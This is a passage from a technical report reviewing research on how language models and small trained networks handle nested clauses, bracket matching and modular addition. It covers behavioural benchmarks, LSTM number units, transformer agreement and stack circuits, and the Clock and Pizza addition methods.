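Each extra nested clause also makes a sentence longer, so a model that fails at depth six may simply have trouble with long inputs. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, separated the effects of depth and length by training small transformers on a simple grammar of nested parentheses. They lengthened the test strings either by adding completed groups side by side, which keeps the depth constant, or by opening more parentheses without closing them, which increases it.

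The network's predictions stayed accurate as shallow strings grew longer, but its error increased with depth. Putting other material before the deep part made little difference, even when that material was ungrammatical.

The network more likely failed because it had learned predictions suited to shallow contexts than because it lacked memory. Very deep contexts almost never appeared in training. Memory is a poor explanation because the correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every test string, so the network could make the same prediction each time without knowing how many parentheses were open. Schulz and colleagues suspect that training failed to find the right solution, but they don't rule out that the network was unable to represent it.

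They also gave ten arithmetic expressions to GPT-5.1 Instant, from late 2025. It solved all five with shallow nesting but only two of the five nested seven deep, even though the shallow ones had more terms. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, solved them all in three to four minutes each. Ten expressions are too few to establish much, and the Thinking model may have used a calculator.

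Input length does affect accuracy when models write out their reasoning. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models from 2025 on four tasks, including judging whether brackets match, with inputs of 2 to 500 items. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with input size, but more slowly for larger models. On the addition task, a model twice the size could add about 1.6 times as many numbers before its accuracy fell by the same amount.

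A correct method that occasionally slips would produce an exponential decline in accuracy as inputs get longer. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, a hundred steps all succeed about 61% of the time, and five hundred about 8%. The unreliable stack from the opening comparison behaves like this. Falling accuracy on long inputs is therefore compatible with a general procedure, but it doesn't prove there is one, because other methods can decline at a similar rate.

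The closest evidence for models released in 2026 comes from logic problems rather than nested sentences. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports results on yes-or-no questions that need increasingly long chains of deduction. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 performed similarly up to depth 12, became much less accurate between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at 22. Deeper problems were also longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of depth and length. It does show that strong models can still have a depth limit even with plenty of room for written reasoning, though the limit for nested clauses may be quite different.

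### People and models on the same sentences

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave people and 31 models the same questions about seven types of difficult sentence. People averaged 28.3% overall and 32.3% on sentences with two nested clauses, such as "the man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". On the nested sentences, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025, scored 98%. GPT-4.1 scored 90%, and the largest Llama 3.2 model, from 2024, scored 88%. Some small models did no better than people.

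The people and the models were tested under very different conditions. Each person read one test sentence after two practice items. They saw each word for 400 milliseconds, couldn't go back, and had five seconds to answer before being marked wrong. A transformer can attend to every earlier word while it produces its answer. People's low scores therefore reflect hurried reading without aids, and people might have done much better with the sentence on paper. In Hardt's informal survey, nine people got 61% right at depth two and 53% at depth three.

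The questions also don't rule out the positional trick. They always concern the deepest clause, as in "who did the student like?", and the correct answer is the noun before "the student". A score of 98% could therefore come from the two-nouns rule that Hardt's follow-ups were designed to block.

Results on the other sentence types give some support to the idea that memory explains the models' advantage. Four of the types were garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation they then have to abandon, such as "the chef hired last month worked overtime". These put less strain on memory, and GPT-5 averaged only 46.8% on them at low reasoning effort, compared with 93.7% on the other three types. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models do well on nested sentences because they can hold more in memory, but present this as a conjecture that needs its own test.

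They also compared each nested sentence with an easier right-branching version. The nested version was harder for people and for models of middling ability. The weakest models tended to do badly on both versions, and the strongest did well on both. A human-like difference between the two versions can therefore appear and then disappear as models get stronger, so it is weak evidence about whether a model and people use the same method.

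Unequal conditions can also favour people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews work on noun-verb agreement in nested clauses, where GPT-2 and similar models fell below chance on some sentences that people handle better. Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models had not. According to Lappin, when Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, the smaller version of Chinchilla, a 2022 model, did at least as well as people, and the larger version did better on almost every structure.

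### What examples in the prompt add

Solved examples may clarify the task for a model or teach it a method, and only the first is compatible with the extra-memory test.

Hardt favours the first explanation, that GPT-4 may have learned the grammar of nested clauses and the examples help it understand the task. This fits GPT-3.5, which went from 54.5% to 100% at depth one with five examples. It fits GPT-4 less well, because GPT-4 was already perfect at depth one without examples. GPT-4 evidently understood the question and the answer format, so the examples must have contributed something else at depth four. They may have shown that a strange string of nouns was a real sentence with nested clauses, or which nouns to pick.

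The effect also varies in ways that are hard to explain if the examples only clarified the task. Five examples lowered the larger Llama 3 model's accuracy at depth four from 45.5% to 9.5%. GPT-4's accuracy on the next clause out at depth four was 43.5% with 20 examples, 84% with 25 and 69% with 30. Each setting had 200 sentences, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

A better test would use examples that don't reveal the answer pattern for the tested depth. Amouyal and colleagues came closer to this with prompts that included sentences with one nested clause (depth one), such as "the doctor that the nurse called checked on the patient yesterday", but none with two. The strongest models still did very well at depth two. A further test could give examples at depths one and two, then ask about every clause in sentences at depths three to six. This would show whether the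 models can extend a pattern beyond the depths shown in the prompt.

Researchers can also test a model without questions or examples by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible next words. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) recommends this because many verbs can complete a nested sentence, which makes free completion hard to score. After "the report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", for example, "was" should be more likely than "were", because the subject is "the report". Researchers can then separately vary the depth of nesting and whether each noun is singular or plural. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang measured the surprisal of grammatical and ungrammatical nested sentences in GPT-2 (2019) and Gemma 2 (2024). Both models distinguished the two kinds on average, but less sharply than people did. That difference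 is hard to interpret, because a probability also reflects how common the words and the construction are.

### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning can greatly improve a model's accuracy on nested sentences. On CenterBench's easy questions about implausible sentences at depth six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 43% to 91.9% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it scored 94.6% on the plausible sentences, so the gap between plausible and implausible sentences shrank from 38 points to less than three. In Amouyal and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on double center embedding from 25% to 86%.

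These results contradict the claim by Ziv and colleagues that there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change how models handle center embedding. Claude could work out the structure when it wrote out its steps, so its plausibility gap didn't come from a complete inability to do so.

Reasoning does not always improve accuracy. The extra text gives a model more storage, but also more chances to replace a correct answer. Reasoning lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on double center embedding by 27 points. On CenterBench's medium questions at depth one, it lowered Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences from 95% to 82.5%. Some traces contained a correct count of the things in the sentence, followed by doubts and a wrong final answer. In another trace, Gemini rejected the answer that a teacher had read a mailman his rights, although the sentence's grammar required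 it.

The larger difficulty for the extra-memory test is that writing can turn even the two-nouns rule into a general procedure. In a single pass, a model with only that rule can answer questions only about the deepest clause. With room to write, it can use the same crossing-out method as a reader with a pencil. For "the teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", it first writes that the driver saw the student. It then removes "the driver saw", which leaves "the teacher the student hit is happy", and applies the same rule to get "the student hit the teacher".

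This procedure works even on sentences where the mirror rule fails, if the model also recognises clauses such as "that slept", which have no separate noun of their own. Written reasoning could therefore produce a large gain even if the single pass implements only the two-nouns rule.

How a researcher prompts for written reasoning also matters. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking on brackets nested up to five deep, using a prompt that described the stack algorithm. This is a useful test of whether a model can follow a general procedure, but it doesn't qualify as an extra-memory test, because the prompt supplies the method as well as the storage.

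If a model only lacks storage, its range should extend gradually as it writes more. Amouyal and colleagues compared only reasoning on and off, or low and high effort, so their results can't show whether this happens. Finer control over how much the model writes would show it.

### What better sentences could not settle

Researchers could improve these tests by mixing clause types so that the mirror rule fails, using the same words in plausible and implausible versions, and varying depth and length separately. If a model then answered every question correctly in a single pass, down to depth twenty, that would rule out many simple heuristics, but the model might still have a separate set of rules for each of those depths. It might also be using a more complicated positional rule that works for every type of sentence in the test but fails on some other type.

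Errors are often the best behavioural clue to the method a model uses, but GPT-5 makes so few on double center embedding that there is little to analyse. Testers can look for more deeply nested sentences on which it fails, but a failure there could come from a missing rule, too little capacity, or an input so unusual that some other part of the model's processing goes wrong. A researcher has to intervene inside the network to distinguish these causes.

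## Internal mechanisms for nested agreement and matching brackets

Subject-verb agreement lets researchers trace a single fact through a network: whether the subject is singular or plural. To continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", a language model has to retain the number of "keys" and not use that of "cabinet", which is singular and closer to the verb. Nested clauses make this harder because a second subject appears before the first subject's verb. For one type of network, researchers understood well enough how the model stored a subject's number to predict which nested sentences it would get wrong.

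### A memory with room for one subject

Before transformers replaced them, many language models were LSTMs. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell that holds one value. An input gate i controls how much new information enters the cell, and a forget gate f controls how much of the old value stays:

new value = f × old value + i × incoming value

Suppose a plural noun contributes +1, a singular noun contributes −1, and the cell starts at 0 with f = 1. At "keys" the input gate opens (i = 1), and the cell's value becomes 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. At "cabinet" the input gate is closed (i = 0), so the value stays at 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1. When the network predicts the verb, the stored value raises the probability of plural verbs. The cell then returns to 0 and can store another subject's number.

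In 2019, Yair Lakretz and others found units that work roughly like this in an English LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. When they disabled each of its 1,300 units in turn, only two of the ablations pushed long-distance agreement towards chance, one for singular subjects and the other for plural ones. Agreement between neighbouring words survived because other units store the number of the latest noun or verb until the next one arrives. The activity of a few further units followed the structure of the sentence and could control when the two long-distance units store and release a subject's number.

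Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the work in Italian with an existing LSTM and 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. They disabled units in order of importance and tested sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb. Average accuracy fell to chance after two units were disabled, and every model reached chance by the third. Disabling more units lowered accuracy to around 10%, because the models then chose a singular verb by default. The gates behaved as described above in 19 of the 20 models. Gender agreement between nouns and adjectives depended on similarly few units.

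The researchers reasoned that a network with so little storage should fail when it has to remember two subjects at once. They expected this failure only when the second subject came before the first subject's verb and other words separated the second subject from its own verb. If the first subject's verb had already appeared, the number unit would be free again. If the second subject was right next to its verb, the short-lived units could hold its number long enough. The table gives English translations of their four sentence types and the results for the second subject's verb when the two subjects differ in number.

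| Sentence type | Example | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short gap | the son says that the boy loves | correct | almost no errors |
| Successive, long gap | the son says that the friend next to the boy knows | correct | almost no errors |
| Nested, short gap | the son that the boy observes avoids | none | many errors, but better than chance |
| Nested, long gap | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | failure | worse than chance |

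As the researchers had predicted, the network failed on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the *main* subject, which was still stored in the number unit. It got the main verb right more often than not. General trouble with long sentences would not produce this pattern, because the main subject and its verb are always further apart than the inner pair.

On this evidence, the network seems to have learned a bounded heuristic that only ever covers one subject, rather than a general procedure with one memory slot. In nested sentences, its second most important number unit also stored the main subject's number, but less reliably. The network therefore already had a little spare storage, which held a second copy of the same fact. Adding more units with the same connections would presumably produce more copies. To handle two subjects, the network would need a rule for storing the second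 subject's number separately, and it shows no sign of one, so it would be expected to fail the extra-memory test.

Lakretz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a truly recursive mechanism should be similar at each level of nesting, whereas this network uses one set of units for the outer subject and another for the inner one.

### Testing the same prediction on people

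The researchers then asked whether people have a similar bottleneck. They showed 61 Italian students 540 sentences each, at two words per second, and asked them to report errors. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number, and the researchers counted how often people missed the error.

If people also stored number in very few units, they should make more errors on the inner verb than on the main one. A mismatch between the two subjects did cause more errors at the inner verb, even though its subject was closer. People should also do worse when a phrase separates the inner subject from its verb. They made somewhat more errors in that case, but the extra effect of a mismatch was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not confirm this prediction.

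People also stayed above chance on the inner verb of the hardest sentences, where the network fell below it. The margin was small (p = 0.028), and feedback after every sentence may have helped them. Lakretz and colleagues suggest the difference might be one of degree, with networks able to keep one long dependency open and people able to keep two. Testing this would require sentences with three such dependencies, which most people can hardly process.

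The networks had seen very few deeply nested sentences, but extra training data raised the limit without removing it. The same group had also trained LSTMs on an artificial language with nesting up to five levels deep. Those networks again developed a sparse mechanism, and they failed on sentences nested more deeply than any in training.

A network of fixed size would eventually fail even if it had learned a general procedure. But a limit caused by storage should depend on the number of units and their precision, and this limit instead matched the nesting depth of the training sentences, which suggests that the networks had learned something specific to those depths. A stronger test would train networks of different sizes on the same sentences and check whether the limit changes.

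### GPT-2 and later agreement circuits

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English versions of the nested sentences. When the inner verb came right after its subject, as in "the keys that the man holds are", the models made almost no errors on that verb. When three words separated the two, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", all four models fell below chance on the inner verb if its subject was singular and the nouns on either side of that subject were plural.

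The result resembles the LSTM's failure but differs in detail. GPT-2 fell below chance only when a singular inner subject came between two plural nouns, while the English LSTM tested alongside it also did so when a plural inner subject came between two singular nouns. If the main subject had filled GPT-2's only memory slot, GPT-2 should have failed in both cases. All the models also made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones. A preference for plural verbs, combined with two nearby plural nouns, could explain GPT-2's errors even if it had enough memory. The researchers didn't know how transformers handled agreement, so they couldn't have used a known mechanism to predict the failure.

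These results describe old models, and the larger version of Chinchilla has since outperformed people on almost all such sentences. The method of working out a mechanism and then predicting its errors is still useful.

Researchers have since traced number agreement through transformers in more detail. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*) found an attention head in Google's Gemma that writes the subject's number along a single direction in the residual stream. The sign of the value along that direction determines whether it promotes singular or plural verbs, much like the two-way coding in some of the Italian LSTMs.

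Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the whole route in Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion weights whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. They reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head:

- Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and little to singular ones.
- The head copies this information to the position just before the verb.
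- Eight neurons there change the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms, some of them in the wrong direction.

The researchers ran two causal tests on sentences like "the key to the cabinet is", measuring the model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in log probability. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average removed 78% of that preference. Replacing it with activity from the matching plural sentence ("the keys to the cabinet") moved the preference 83% of the way to its value for the plural sentence. Intervening on all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, produced only slightly higher figures.

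The circuit was found using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, but it had similar effects in sentences with relative clauses and in real sentences from Wikipedia. This is good evidence that it isn't tied to one sentence pattern, although it failed when an adverb was added. The tests varied the material between one subject and one verb, so they don't show what happens when two subjects come before either of their verbs.

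The head passes the information through a single dimension of its output. Unlike the LSTM with its single slot, a transformer keeps a separate record for each word. The same head could therefore send "singular" from "man" when the model is about to predict "holds", and "plural" from "keys" when it is about to predict "are". Using a single dimension would then not limit how many subjects can be waiting for their verbs. The difficulty would lie in choosing the right noun each time, so researchers looking for a depth limit should study what directs the head's attention.

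The circuit also changed while behaviour stayed fairly stable. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when two heads in layer 15 carried the information. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end. A stable score therefore doesn't show that a mechanism found at one point in training is still in use later.

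### Matching brackets without a visible stack

Researchers know exactly what a correct method for matching brackets has to track. An obvious sign of such a method would be a head that attends from each position to the innermost open bracket, the top of the stack. The two-layer construction described earlier contains such a head, and so do some trained networks. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a network can match brackets without one.

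Their argument starts from the fact that a completed pair of brackets has no effect on which bracket must close next. After `([`, the next closing bracket has to be square, and the same is true after `([{}` or `([{}{}{}`. If each completed pair left a trace, the traces would add up until they outweighed the information about `([`. To work at every length, the network must therefore make the effects of each pair's opening and closing brackets cancel.

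Let v(x) be the information that attention copies from an earlier bracket x, and let w(x,q) be the weight that the current bracket q gives to x, before the network rescales the weights to add up to one. For an opening bracket a and its partner b, cancellation means:

w(a,q) · v(a) + w(b,q) · v(b) = 0

Since v(a) and v(b) don't depend on q, this can hold for every q only if the ratio of w(a,q) to w(b,q) is the same for every q. This is the balance condition. Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, two-layer transformers must satisfy it to make the best possible predictions at every length, and that a suitable network can make those predictions whenever the condition holds. Their proof assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's kind and depth.

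The condition allows even uniform attention, where every bracket gets the same weight, so a network can meet it without attending to the top of the stack. On `([{}`, such a network can add "round at depth 1", "square at depth 2" and "curly at depth 3", then subtract "curly at depth 3" when the curly bracket closes. This leaves the round and square brackets in the sum, and an MLP can pick out the deeper one, which is square. A plot of the attention would look uniform, even though the sum holds the same list of open brackets as a stack. A researcher can find that list only by considering the attention, the copied information and the MLP together.

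This solution works for strings of any length, but only up to a fixed nesting depth. It has a separate code for each kind of bracket at each depth up to that limit, and the MLP in the proof gets wider as the limit rises. In this report's terms, it is a bounded heuristic for nesting.

Wen and colleagues also found many different attention patterns in two-layer networks trained to at least 97% accuracy, and most of these networks didn't attend to the top of the stack. Networks with better-balanced attention tended to do better on strings longer than those in training, and penalizing imbalance during training improved accuracy on longer strings. Balance was therefore a better guide to length generalization than whether an attention pattern looked like a stack.

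The researchers also prove that deleting parts of a large enough random transformer can make it approximate any given smaller one. A single weight matrix in a working network may therefore look no different from random numbers. This is a reason for caution when interpreting parts in isolation, but the researchers say it doesn't contradict work that traces how the parts of a circuit combine.

### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

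*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tests whether networks use the information that probes can read from them. Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They trained others on harder sets of strings, with up to 40 kinds of bracket and depths of up to 18. They could read three quantities to some degree: the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the tree of nested pairs, and the position of the innermost open bracket. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The second layer's attention went almost entirely to the innermost open bracket.

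The researchers then interfered with each quantity and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. Removing the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect. Removing the eight dimensions most relevant to distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 48.5. But in the networks trained on the harder strings, preventing the second layer from attending to the innermost open bracket lowered accuracy by an average of 96.7 points. Blocking a random connection in the same networks lowered it by 1.4 points.

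These networks clearly depend on finding the innermost open bracket, but they may also use depth. The probes read the output of the last layer, after attention has already found the bracket, so removing depth there comes too late to affect the search. When Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the signals that determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Depth or distance, or something encoded along with them, therefore probably helps the network find the bracket. A test of whether a network uses some information has to intervene before the step that would use it.

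Probes can also succeed on untrained networks, which is another reason to be cautious about them. Ji, Wang and Sun, whose work is described below, found that a probe could recover nesting depth quite accurately (R² = 0.86) from Pythia-1B with random starting weights. Because the network was untrained, the depth information can't have been part of a learned method.

The small networks didn't all learn the same circuit. One additional run reached similar accuracy using the first layer's attention for the search. In a subject-verb agreement version of the experiment, blocking the second layer's connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers.

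These interventions show what the networks need for strings no deeper than those in training, but not what happens at greater depths. A head that finds the innermost open bracket could rely on a rule that works at any depth, or on a separate code for each depth in the training data. Blocking its attention would cause the same collapse in both cases.

### Reliable and unreliable parts in the same model

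Pretrained language models learn to match brackets from ordinary text and code. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven of them, from the smallest GPT-2 to models with seven billion weights. The models had to finish lines of code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing parentheses. Each model's vocabulary has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model had to choose among these four. All seven models were perfect when the line needed one or two. Most did badly on three and four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four.

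The researchers then looked at which of the four answer tokens each attention head and neuron promoted. Most of the useful heads and neurons were reliable for only one answer. In CodeLlama, a seven-billion-weight model trained for programming, 27 heads were at least 70% accurate on one of the four answers, six on two answers, and only one on all four. That head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open. It was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96% because other parts promoted wrong answers.

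To test this explanation, Rai and colleagues multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. They strengthened the same heads whatever the correct answer was, so the change didn't simply favour long answers. Strengthening twenty heads left general programming scores about the same in two of the three models tested and improved them in the third.

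The models made errors because unreliable parts had too much influence on the answer. When researchers removed this interference, without giving the models more memory, the errors disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that a network can fail at a task while containing the information needed to get it right. Linguists make the same claim about people when they distinguish competence from performance, but here an intervention supports it.

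The heads that Rai and colleagues call sound may still not implement a general procedure. The test lines came from four fixed templates, and only the printed number varied within each, so a head could pass by recognising the template and looking up its answer. Showing that a head counts or matches parentheses would require more varied code, with some parentheses already closed and more than four open. The intervention's success shows that the right answer was available inside the models, but not that they computed it by a method that extends to five parentheses.

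### A stack code in a pretrained model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for a stack for matching brackets in Pythia-1B. They mainly wanted to compare two ways of studying training, and needed a known circuit as a reference. They gave the model strings with four kinds of bracket nested up to 16 deep and assigned roles to 26 of its 144 attention heads and MLPs.

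The circuit has five stages. The first layer encodes the current bracket, and the next few update a record of the open brackets. Attention heads in later layers read which kind of bracket has to be closed. An MLP in layer 11 helps convert this into the closing bracket, and the last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The researchers describe the record as a row of slots. Each open bracket contributes one pattern showing that its slot is occupied and another showing its kind, and the patterns add up. They fitted this code for six slots, then removed it from the parts that update the record. The model's accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The model therefore depends on this code to close brackets. Accuracy also fell on ordinary text containing brackets, from 83.6% to 58.2%, although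 that test covered only 177 closing brackets.

The starting accuracy was low partly because 77% of the model's errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal at those points too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time. Its scores therefore understate how well it tracks nesting, though it still gets a fair number of brackets wrong.

The description also leaves some of the computation unexplained. Ji and colleagues restricted 24 parts of the model to writing only the information they had named: the current symbol, the stack, the position and the answer. The model then kept 76.3% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Letting each part also write to 64 unnamed directions raised this to 91.9%. The 23.7% lost under the first restriction might be noise or minor detail, or it might include computation the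 model uses on unusual strings.

Some parts lowered accuracy, as in the models that Rai and colleagues studied. Removing the answer information written by any one of the last three MLPs improved accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. One head in layer 7 helped early in training, but by step 32,000 the model did better without it, and at the end of training a different head in the same layer was helping. The layer-13 head that carries number agreement in Pythia-1B isn't among the 26 parts of the bracket circuit, so finding a stack code for brackets is little evidence of how the model handles nested clauses.

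Ji and colleagues compared the codes for slots 1 to 15 in a separate set of strings where brackets only opened. The arrangement of the four bracket kinds had nearly the same shape in every slot, although it was about six times larger in slot 15 than in slot 1. This similarity is evidence for a general rule, because a table with unrelated entries for each depth would show it only by chance. It resembles the likeness between levels that Lakretz and colleagues expected of a recursive mechanism but didn't find in their LSTMs.

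But in a string where brackets only open, the tenth open bracket is also the tenth symbol. A model that stored only its recent input could produce similar patterns without tracking which brackets are still open. The comparison also covers only how the model stores brackets, not how it adds and removes them. Evidence for a general rule would have to show that the model performs the same update at depth three and depth twelve, including after some brackets have closed.

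The LSTM studies could predict a failure because they had identified a resource with a small, countable capacity that was already full when the second subject appeared. Nobody has identified a comparable limit in Pythia-1B's stack code. The interventions show that the model uses the code, but they don't predict the depth at which the code should stop working. One could look for such a limit by measuring how well the code separates the four kinds of bracket in each slot as strings with both opening and closing brackets get deeper. The next step would be to use those measurements to predict where errors should begin, then test the model on new strings.

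## Internal mechanisms for addition

Researchers can test a network on all 12,769 ways to add two numbers below 113, which is impossible for the endless supply of bracket strings. This lets them check that the network is always right before studying how it gets its answers. They have worked out the methods of some small networks trained only to add. In language models trained on ordinary text, some researchers have found a loose collection of rules for addition, while others have found something closer to an algorithm, sometimes in the same models.

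### Adding angles

Addition modulo 12 works like a clock. When a sum reaches 12, the count starts again at 0, so 10 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right. Each number had its own token, so the input contained no digits.

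The researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The network then combines the points for a and b according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

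Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

In addition modulo 12 with k = 1, each number is 30 degrees further round the circle than the one before. For 10 + 4, the number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and the number 4 is at 120 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.866. The first identity gives −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866. The point (0.5, 0.866) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87 and 8 scores −1. No step subtracts 12, because a full turn of 360 degrees returns to the same point.

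With a modulus of 113, a single circle barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores. Different wrong answers score well on different circles, so the gap is larger in the total. If all five circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

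Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence for this account. Activity throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers lay almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles. A formula with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of the variation in the final scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is much stronger evidence than a circuit diagram because it shows what the network calculates as well as where.

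Both the method and a table with 12,769 entries would be correct for every pair, but the method covers all the pairs with one rule. Even so, the network stores a separate angle for each of its 113 numbers and has no way to work out an angle for a new one. Results from this task can't establish whether the network would have learned to add numbers of any size.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that place numbers on a circle don't all add them in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had attention weights that stayed constant for every input, and used a method they call the Pizza, which works inside the circle instead of along its edge.

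The Pizza method starts by averaging the two points. Their midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives the position of a + b. But the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and this factor carries over into the scores:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

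Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

When c is the correct answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1, so the Clock score is 1 for every pair, while the Pizza score still depends on the difference between a and b. The table shows this for four sums modulo 12 whose answer is 2.

| Sum | Difference | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
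| 11 + 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails on the last sum because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. 11 and 5 have the same midpoint, but their sum has a different answer. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still cause errors. The network reduces these errors by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network 100%.

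The researchers used the difference between the formulas to measure how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs whose numbers differ by the same amount, relative to its variation over all pairs. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. They also measured whether a small change to the code for either number affects the scores in the same way, as it should if the network averages the inputs, since averaging treats both alike. The effects were 99% similar in the Pizza network and 33% similar in the Clock network. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

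Someone who recorded only each network's top answer could miss this. The full set of scores is enough to identify the method without intervening inside the network. This would not work for the two networks that He and colleagues built, because their outputs were identical.

The architecture helps explain which method a network learns. The Clock must multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel and others that didn't use circles at all. Therefore, knowing the task and the method a similar network uses is not enough to identify a new network's method.

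### A bag of heuristics in language models

Language models can add without having been trained specifically for it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined four of these models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Every number was small enough to be a single token, and the circuit search used only problems the model answered correctly.

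In Llama3-8B, activation patching revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness compares the correct answer's score with the highest score for any answer, so it can be high even when the circuit ranks the correct answer a close second.

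About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers plotted when each neuron was active and looked up which answers it promoted. They sorted the neurons by several kinds of rule:

- A range rule applies when a number or the result lies within certain limits, such as 150 to 180.
- A remainder rule applies when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
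- A digit-pattern rule applies when certain digits appear in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- Other neurons respond when the two numbers are equal or, in division, promote a small set of unrelated answers.

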